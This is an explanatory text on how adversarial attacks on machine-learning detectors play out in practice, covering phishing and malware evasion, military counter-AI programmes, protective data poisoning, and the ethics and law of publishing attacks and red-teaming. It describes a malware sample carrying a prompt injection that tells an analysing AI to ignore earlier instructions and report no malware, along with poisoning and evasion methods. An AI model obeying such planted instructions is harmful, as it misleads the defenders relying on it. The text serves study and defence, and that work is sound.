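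Researchers often don't check whether an altered file still works. Li and colleagues found that in many studies, researchers assume somebody can tell. In one study of data poisoning, the researchers altered malware without testing whether it could still do anything malicious.

### Which attacks met which defences

Li and colleagues traced how attacks and defences followed one another for three kinds of detector. The table simplifies their account.

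| Detector | First attack | Defence | Next attack | Later defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, for PDF files | Files developed on a stand-in model | Several different classifiers vote | Malicious code hidden in a harmless file | Analysis of what the file's code does |
| PDFrate again | Genetic algorithm | Fewer queries and a stricter threshold | A search that needs fewer queries | Features that the attacker's changes don't affect |
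| Drebin, for Android apps | Changes to the few most important features | Weight spread over more features | Parts copied from harmless apps | A score that additions can't lower |
| Neural networks | Four gradient attacks | Adversarial training | A mixture of attacks | Adversarial training on mixtures |

The defences in the last column were the best available in 2021, but the leading Android defences and the code analysis for PDFs both raised too many false alarms. Neural networks trained on mixtures of attacks still failed against other mixtures and malware made to resemble harmless programs.

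The Android defence in which adding features can't lower an app's score ignores evidence that the app is harmless. Suppose an app gets 5 points of suspicion for what it does, and a detector subtracts a point for each feature typical of harmless apps. An attacker can bring the score down to 0 by adding five such features. If the detector never subtracts points, no attack that only adds features can lower the score. But a harmless app that does something slightly unusual can't offset its points either, so we should expect some extra false alarms.

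Li and colleagues write that each attack or defence triggered the next, but their own evidence doesn't always support this. They say the voting defence for PDFs led to the attack that hides malicious code in a harmless file. But they also report that the defence's designers had tested it against that attack, which must therefore have existed already. So the table shows which methods researchers compared, but it doesn't reliably show which ones led to others.

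In several rows, the same researchers also made two moves in succession. For example, the paper that proposed limiting queries to PDFrate also presented the search that needs fewer queries. Biggio and Roli recommend this kind of proactive contest, in which researchers both attack and defend. None of the moves in the table came from a criminal, and Li and colleagues list studying adversarial malware "in the wild" as a task for future research.

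### What phishers do instead

Phishing pages imitate the login page of a bank or other well-known company to steal passwords. Many detectors compare a page's appearance with that of the real one, so they are an obvious target for the image attacks described earlier. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for signs that phishers use such attacks. The group included people from Meta and the security company Norton.

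They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found none that involved adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector that its customers were using. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand.

Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient. They found tricks that attackers had known for decades, such as blurring a company's logo or adding a pattern to the background.

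These tricks have a drawback that detector tests don't measure. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked 470 people to tell real webpages from fake ones. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the real ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had fooled a detector, including some from the July 2022 collection.

People recognised the criminals' altered pages as fake more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. Yuan and colleagues also altered pages themselves in four ways. Three of these fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, but the fourth, adding spelling mistakes, fooled fewer because participants noticed the mistakes. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably did better than they would at home. A phisher may still accept fooling fewer people, since a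 page that the detector blocks doesn't fool anyone.

The July 2022 data could have missed the best attacks. It contained pages that the detector was unsure about, so it left out any phishing page that the detector confidently labelled harmless. Biggio and Roli argue that a serious attacker would aim for that kind of confident mistake. A finished page also doesn't reliably show how it was made, because a blurred logo may come from a gradient calculation or from a phisher's guess. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, and write that real attackers may compute gradients even though nobody can prove it yet.

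Nobody seems to have found stronger evidence since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier conclusion for software that watches network traffic for intruders. Real attackers can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it. The paper describes simple alterations, made without any knowledge of the model, as more practical.

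Gradients may also matter less than researchers' attention to them suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses them to decide which bytes of a file to change, but acknowledges that a criminal might instead try random changes and keep the best. In its tests, gradients identified the important bytes well, so trying many more candidates at each step helped only a little. A criminal without gradients would need more attempts, but that is no great obstacle if he has his own copy of the detector.

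Old attacks sometimes still work after a defence is updated. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser after Google had updated it, and found that an evasion technique from earlier research still worked against one of its two classifiers. If phishers can keep using an old method, they have little reason to develop a new one.

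Malware authors have started to experiment with attacks on language models. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample that contained a prompt injection, a message instructing any AI system analysing the malware to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found none. The message failed against the models Check Point tried, and the sample looked more like a prototype than a finished weapon. But it was written less than three years after researchers began to discuss prompt injection, and writing it required no mathematics.

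### Why simple tricks are enough

In most research papers, the attacker faces one model, but a criminal usually faces several layers of defence, many of which don't use machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that involve large numbers of messages or queries, and only a few messages reach the last, where deep learning is most useful.

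Suppose each of Facebook's four layers independently stopped half of all spam, so that about 6% got through. A spammer who could always evade the last layer would still get only 12.5% of messages through, and might do better by opening more accounts.

An attacker also gets little feedback from Facebook. Its decision on whether to block a message depends on several layers of checks and may come some time after he posts it, so he can't tell which of his changes helped. By contrast, Graham-Cumming's 2004 attack on his own spam filter worked because each message sent back a signal when somebody opened it.

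A 2021 contest showed that attackers can defeat AI detectors with skill instead of calculation. Participants had to get phishing pages past detectors whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted last. Researchers who judge an attack by its number of queries would prefer the winners' method, but a criminal who pays staff by the hour might prefer the third-placed team's.

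Few researchers measure costs in money. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of people's work. The head of AI at the security company Sophos wrote that calculating an adversarial example is cheap, but that it is expensive to build a tool that can produce many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise.

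Companies seem to have drawn the same conclusion as the criminals. When Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked people who build machine-learning systems whether they protected them, one replied, "Why do so?" In 2020, Microsoft researchers had interviewed people at 28 organisations, and 25 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their systems. This may be negligence, but it may also be sensible, since a company with a limited budget should spend it on defending against the attacks it actually gets.

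Apruzzese and colleagues argue for this kind of budgeting. They think a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. The same defence would count as broken by the standards Carlini and colleagues set for image classifiers. Both views can be right, because researchers want to know whether a defence works in principle, while a bank wants fewer customers to lose their savings this year.

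### Counter-AI

Armed forces have more money than phishers and care less about the cost of a single success. They use the term counter-AI for efforts to deceive or degrade an opponent's AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists three dangers for military systems: poisoned training data, printed patches that hide an object from a camera, and theft of the model. Theft matters partly because it gives the enemy white-box access. The enemy may also get that access by capturing a drone whose owner hasn't encrypted or erased the software on board.

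In 2019 the American research agency DARPA started the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Its researchers worked on the theory of why models fail and on defences against many kinds of attack at once. Its best-known products are tools for testing. Armory runs attacks against defences under the same conditions each time, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had begun earlier, is a library of attacks and defences. GARD also supported the work of Braunegg's group on APRICOT, a collection of photographed patches.

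DARPA ended GARD in 2024 and passed its results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Anyone can download GARD's main tools, including attackers. The program gave the armed forces better ways to measure how easily a model fails, but no general guarantee that a model won't fail.

In March 2025 DARPA announced another programme, SABER, to test AI systems that the armed forces already have. Researchers had mostly demonstrated their attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). These demonstrations don't show how well an attack would work in a war. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs SABER, said that nobody had a well-developed way to test whether AI systems in use on the battlefield were vulnerable to such attacks.

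SABER is meant to create a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their faults. The team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of exercises, improving its methods between exercises. Bastian is particularly interested in combinations of attacks, such as an enemy breaking into a vehicle's computer and also putting a misleading pattern in front of its camera.

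DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer that runs a model counts as a valid attack. This is closer to how Apruzzese's group describes real attackers, who target the whole system and not only the model. The programme covers AI that classifies what it sees and excludes language models.

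SABER is due to last 24 months, and contractors had until May 2025 to submit proposals, so it should run until at least the middle of 2027. It could then compare how well attacks work in the laboratory with how well they work outdoors against a system that soldiers use, which most research in this field does not do. It is unclear how much of that comparison DARPA will publish, since a list of working attacks on American vehicles would be useful to America's enemies.

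### A cardboard box and some tyres

In the best-known story about deceiving a military AI, the people who deceived it used no technology. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a robot to detect people, using a group of Marines walking around it as examples. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

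All eight Marines reached the robot undetected. Its software had learned what walking people look like, and none of them looked like that. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked up dressed in branches stripped from a fir tree.

Scharre heard this story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and no published test report seems to exist. The story may also have been exaggerated in retelling. But Root was in a position to know what happened, and he had little reason to invent a story that makes his own agency's project look bad. It involves one prototype after six days of training, and a system with more varied training data might well have detected the somersaulters.

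The Marines also knew something about their target, because they had spent almost a week watching the engineers collect data. In threat-model terms, they knew the training set, so they could choose something outside it. The phishing pages that confused the company's detector were also unlike its training data, though many of them probably by accident.

The second case comes from a war. From 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base, and later on other aircraft. Their purpose is uncertain. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones, and others thought they were meant to change how warm the aircraft look to a heat camera.

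In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A missile that finds its target by comparing its camera image with stored images might have the same difficulty.

Moore's statement is good evidence that American specialists had noticed the effect. It doesn't show that the Russians intended it, or that tyres have ever saved an aircraft. Nobody has published a comparison of attacks on aircraft with and without tyres. The effect on recognition, at least, would be easy to test by running a few standard models on satellite images of the same type of aircraft with and without them. If the tyres work, whoever runs the recognition model can retrain it on photographs of aircraft with tyres on them, and the Russians can rearrange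 the tyres or use something else.

Both cases fit RAND's finding that there are often cheaper ways to hide than adversarial patterns. Unlike a pattern optimised for one model, these tricks don't depend on the details of the network, so an attacker who knows nothing about the software can still try them. But a human guard would notice giggling from inside a box, and analysts who looked at the satellite images could clearly see the aircraft under the tyres. The tricks are most useful where nobody checks the machine's answer, or where there is no time to.

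### Could the real race be secret?

Criminals and armies have good reasons not to publish their attacks. A phisher who finds a way past a bank's detector can no longer use it if he tells anyone, and the same is true of an air force that finds a way past an enemy's detector. Security companies are often just as secretive about their defences. The public evidence could therefore consist mostly of clumsy attacks that somebody caught.

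For years, malware authors paid to test their files on Scan4You, a service that ran them through dozens of antivirus products and reported which ones raised an alarm. An American court convicted one of its operators in 2018. Unlike legitimate services of this kind, Scan4You didn't pass the files on to the antivirus companies, so its customers could keep changing and retesting a file, much as Xu's genetic algorithm does, without the companies learning anything from the attempts. Criminals have thus routinely used black-box attacks of this kind, though not gradient attacks.

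A secret race with much more sophisticated methods is less plausible. Blurred logos still confused a commercial detector in 2022, which suggests that criminals did not commonly need advanced methods. Bastian's remark suggests that even the American armed forces had no established way to attack their own AI systems in 2025. He was asking for proposals, which gave him a reason to stress the gap, and he wouldn't have mentioned a classified programme. But an army that already had a mature classified programme would have less need to advertise for the basic tools.

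The hidden race may well be faster than the one among researchers without being more advanced. Tens of millions of new malicious files appear each year, far more than the number of attacks researchers produce, but most of them may be old programs in new packaging.

Antivirus companies are in the best position to find out, because they can run each year's malware against each year's detector. They could estimate the cost of an attack from what criminals charge one another to repack a file so that detectors miss it.

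## Whose interests does the research serve, and should attacks be published?

Unlike phishers and armies, researchers publish their attacks, and most say they want to make AI systems safer. Making a system safer helps its owner, which may be a hospital, or a police force that wants to identify everyone at a demonstration.

### What researchers say their work is for

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both positive and negative. In *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues used these statements to study what researchers working on attacks and defences think their work is for.

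The four researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "adversar", "robust", "poison" and "attack". This left 154 papers, which they checked by hand and reduced to 91. The conference had singled out 16 of these for high review scores. To decide what to look for, the researchers read most of the 16 and noted recurring assumptions. They then recorded whether each of the 91 papers made those assumptions. At least two people judged each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

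All but three of the papers had an impact statement. The table shows some of the results for the other 88.

| What the statement does | Yes | No | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |
| Mainly repeats the paper's conclusions | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| Mentions a negative effect | 45 | 43 | 0 |

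The most common worry, raised in 23 statements, was security, usually that somebody might misuse a published attack. Only 13 mentioned other harms to society. The few researchers who didn't treat robustness as good in itself often wrote that its value depends on what people use the system for.

Albert and colleagues conclude that most of these researchers want to secure AI systems regardless of what the systems do, and so may not notice that attacks can also protect people. *Camera Adversaria*, a paper about an anti-surveillance design project, similarly argues that the field's language supports surveillance by companies and makes resistance look bad, for example by calling a person who hides from a camera an "adversary".

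But the statements are weak evidence of what researchers believe. The conference required them, and about two thirds mostly repeated the paper's conclusions. Researchers who gave an example use for their work mostly chose self-driving cars or health care. Someone thinking about cars may have called robustness good without considering a police camera. Albert and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the statements being accurate.

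The method may also have influenced the result. The researchers took their categories partly from papers that they later counted, and some of the researchers had already argued in print for using attacks to protect people. They also left out attacks that reveal private training data, although people can use these to investigate a company. Interviewing people who work on attacks and defences would be a better test, especially if they were asked whether they would help to harden a police database.

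The group also recorded who paid for the research. Armed forces helped fund 32 of the 91 papers, other government bodies 60 and industry 28; many papers had several funders. These figures don't show that the money changed anyone's research. The study also didn't compare the military share with how often armed forces fund other work on machine learning.

### Attacks that protect people

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) propose "protective optimization technologies" in *POTs*. These are tools for people whom an automated system harms. People use them from outside the system to change its inputs, so they don't need its owner's cooperation. For example, Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to make the company's software raise fares.

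One of their simulations uses data poisoning to help people with little money in the bank, some of whom a lender's classifier has wrongly refused. Volunteers take out loans and repay them, and the lender's next classifier learns from their records. The volunteers have to work out which loans would help most. Leaving out some details, they solve

$$\min_{P} \sum_{(x,y)\in G} L(x,y;\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in X\cup P} L(x,y;\theta)$$

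*X* is the lender's existing records, *P* is the set of added loans, and *G* is the group of people wrongly refused. As before, *L* is the loss and θ is the classifier's parameters. On the right, the lender trains its classifier on all the records, as it would anyway. On the left, the volunteers choose *P* so that the trained classifier makes the smallest possible errors about *G*.

Kulynych and colleagues tried this on a standard collection of 1,000 German loan records. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the group by nine. The classifier also approved more people who wouldn't repay, especially from the seventh added loan on. The volunteers would need the lender's data or similar data, and enough of them would have to resemble the people they wanted to help. Easier credit also isn't always good for poor borrowers, who pay more for their loans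 and may lose more in the long run.

Another simulation concerns Leonia, a town in New Jersey beside a busy highway. The researchers estimate that the navigation app Waze sends drivers through the town once highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. They calculated which streets the town should slow down, for instance with speed bumps or traffic lights, to keep these drivers out at the least cost. If each chosen street took 75% longer to drive along, the cars would stay on the highway until traffic there slowed to 19 miles an hour. But residents would take longer to get around, and the cars might go through the next town instead.

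In both simulations, someone else ends up worse off. The volunteers may think it fair for the lender to lose out, but Leonia's neighbours have done nothing wrong. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that if several groups use such tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and money will probably have the most effective ones.

In 2020 Sauvik Das coined the term "subversive AI" for the use of adversarial attacks against surveillance by governments and companies. He presented it that year at NeurIPS's *Resistance AI Workshop*, a meeting for people who oppose AI that concentrates power. Fawkes and LowKey, the tools that alter photographs to defeat face recognition, are examples of subversive AI.

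Such tools protect only people who are willing to use them. *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, a later paper by Logas, Garg and colleagues including Das (2024), describes interviews with 15 people who tried Fawkes and LowKey on their own photographs. Most reacted badly. They doubted that the tool was protecting them when they couldn't see any change, and often disliked how they looked when they could. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that making the changes invisible, as developers try to do, may not win users over.

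Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, survey a wider range of uses. In one, a person makes a small change to a photograph before posting it, so that an image generator can't produce a convincing fake from it. In another, a website uses adversarial examples to make puzzles that people can solve but bots can't. The survey also covers hidden marks that help a company prove somebody stole its model, so social good here includes protecting the owners of AI systems.

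The survey's definition of work for social good excludes anything that introduces new kinds of harm to society, so we can't tell whether a tool qualifies until we settle whether it does harm, which is usually what people disagree about. Al-Maliki and colleagues accept that good intentions are hard to measure and that regulators would struggle to decide who should be allowed to develop such attacks.

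### The protester and the robber

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They describe several attacks with good uses. A photographer could alter pictures of a demonstration before posting them, so that software can't identify the people in them. equalAIs, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, alters pictures so that software can't detect faces. A woman who suspects that a face recognition company trained its model on her photograph could use an attack to check, which might help her sue. People refused credit could extract information about the lender's model to find out whether it uses race. Defences against these attacks would also prevent their good uses.

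The same defences protect other people, though. Patients and drivers are safer if nobody can change a diagnosis by tampering with a scan or make a car misread a road sign by putting a sticker on it. Adversarial training works on faces as well as on road signs, so researchers can't publish it for carmakers and withhold it from the police. One of the 2020 NeurIPS papers made the same point in its impact statement.

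Companies can choose their customers, and Albert and colleagues want them to refuse to sell to governments with poor human rights records or to help any client harden a system against protesters. They admit that voluntary measures have limits, as attempts to prevent the abuse of commercial spyware have shown. A government could also hire its own engineers to apply published methods.

Adversarial clothing offers little to a bank robber, who can wear a balaclava to hide his face from witnesses as well as from software. A printed shirt is more useful to a protester who wants to obey a law against masks. Criminal use is a stronger objection when an attack does something that simpler methods can't, such as opening a door that unlocks for only one person's face. It is stronger still for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, because hardly anybody needs such a jailbreak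 for protection. We therefore have to judge each attack by what it makes possible and which systems it defeats.

### Could resistance lead to worse surveillance?

Albert and colleagues also warn that a contest between protesters and police could lead to more intrusive surveillance. They describe it in four steps:

1. A state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters cover their faces with masks.
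2. The state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters put on adversarial clothing.
3. The state uses a newly released toolkit to defend its software against the clothing, and the protesters switch to 3D-printed adversarial glasses.
4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or by their gait, the way they walk.

They call this scenario "not-so-hypothetical" but accept that it may seem far-fetched. They cite research on most of the techniques involved but don't name a state that has taken all four steps.

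Parts of the scenario have happened for other reasons. In July 2020 NIST reported that even the best face recognition programs it tested failed to match between 5% and 50% of faces with masks digitally added. Developers soon released programs that did much better. But people were wearing masks because of the pandemic, and many wanted the software to work so they could unlock their phones.

The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were also using gait recognition from the company Watrix, which said that its system could identify people whose faces were covered or turned away. This fits the last step, but cameras often get a poor view of a face even when nobody is trying to hide it, so the police had a good reason to buy the system even if no protesters had hidden their faces.

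When protesters in Hong Kong covered their faces in 2019, the government banned masks at public gatherings. The ban cost less than installing new sensors, and it let police arrest people for hiding their faces without identifying them first. No well-documented case seems to fit all four steps, and none shows a state abandoning face recognition because of adversarial clothing. Iris scanners would also be a poor replacement in a crowd, because they usually need a close view of the eye.

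A state that switched to gait recognition after such a contest might have bought the technology anyway. Albert and colleagues address the warning mainly to people who harden these systems without asking who will use them, and don't suggest that protesters should stop resisting.

### When publishing an attack helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI planned to release the model in stages and compared this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Other researchers also drew on computer security, but to argue that OpenAI should have published everything sooner. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe warn against relying on the comparison,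 because software flaws are unusually easy to repair.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publishing an attack does little to help attackers who would have found it anyway or don't know how to use it. It most helps people skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it. Defenders benefit if they didn't already know about the weakness, a fix exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

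A flaw in a web browser usually meets these conditions. Attackers may well find it themselves, programmers can often repair it within weeks, and the browser can update itself over the internet. By contrast, in 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no simple and complete repair except to stop using master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called Blaze, a computer security researcher, irresponsible.

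A hypothetical example shows how much repairing a weakness matters. Suppose attackers have a 30% chance of finding the weakness themselves, and nobody will repair it unless a researcher reports it. Publication raises the chance that attackers learn of it from 30% to 100%.

| | Repair reaches 95% of systems | Repair reaches 5% of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher says nothing | 30% at risk | 30% at risk |
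| Researcher publishes at once | 5% at risk | 95% at risk |
| Researcher tells only the manufacturer | 1.5% at risk | 28.5% at risk |

Each figure is the chance that attackers know about the weakness multiplied by the share of systems that still have it. Publication therefore helps if the share left unrepaired is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the weakness anyway. Telling the manufacturer first does better in both columns if the manufacturer acts on the report. If it doesn't, the researcher may have to threaten to publish.

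The company behind a closed chatbot can respond to a jailbreak by updating its filters for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak that works on both may therefore help the chatbot's users and leave the downloaded copies permanently exposed.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which, like locks, are usually much harder to change than software. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. A detector might catch the fake, but a company would have to monitor ordinary calls and accept false alarms.

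Publishing a detector can also help attackers, because they can check their work against it. Researchers at the University of Washington ran their detector on the output of Grover, their fake-news generator, and removed every article it caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect, and the detector improved only after the researchers trained it on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in computer security. They count only the effects on security, so publishing might still be worthwhile for the sake of science. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

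The case for publishing research may be stronger for attacks on AI systems than for fake voices, because somebody can retrain or redesign a vulnerable AI system. The phishers in the last chapter showed no sign of using gradients, so another paper on gradient-based attacks would probably give criminals little. Defenders need such papers, since many have overestimated their defences by testing only against old attacks. Publishing ready-made code is riskier, because it also helps people who couldn't have written it from a description. FAR.AI's decision to publish its prices for jailbreaks but hold back some of the attacks seems a reasonable compromise.

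Publishing a tool that protects people from AI systems can help the companies it is meant to thwart, because they can train their systems against it, as the tests of Fawkes showed. Its developers could hardly have kept it secret, since people had to obtain it to use it, but they could have warned users that the protection might not last.

### What the law allows testers to do

Testers have to try to get round a model's safeguards, but many AI companies' terms of use forbid this. Someone who reports a flaw may therefore lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws.

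Somebody would have to decide who is acting in good faith, or anyone caught asking for bomb instructions could claim to be a tester. If the company decides, it can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could leave that decision to independent bodies such as universities.

US federal law seems to contain no exemption specifically for AI testers. The main law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have been given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law by looking at information they are allowed to see, even if they do it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a chatbot's terms of use is therefore less likely to be a crime, but the Court left open whether written rules can limit access or only technical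 barriers can.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and the department can change it. Testers can avoid most of the risk under that law by running a downloaded model on their own computers, but they can't test closed models this way.

Copyright law may also affect testers, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It has an exemption for good-faith security research on software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a requested exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from AI systems, mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the law on digital locks. The government reviews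 these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

The Justice Department's policy covers people who use their findings mainly to make a type of computer or online service safer, or to protect its users. Someone who queries a police force's face recogniser to help repair it could qualify, but someone who sends the same queries to help protesters hide from it might not, because the protesters aren't its users.
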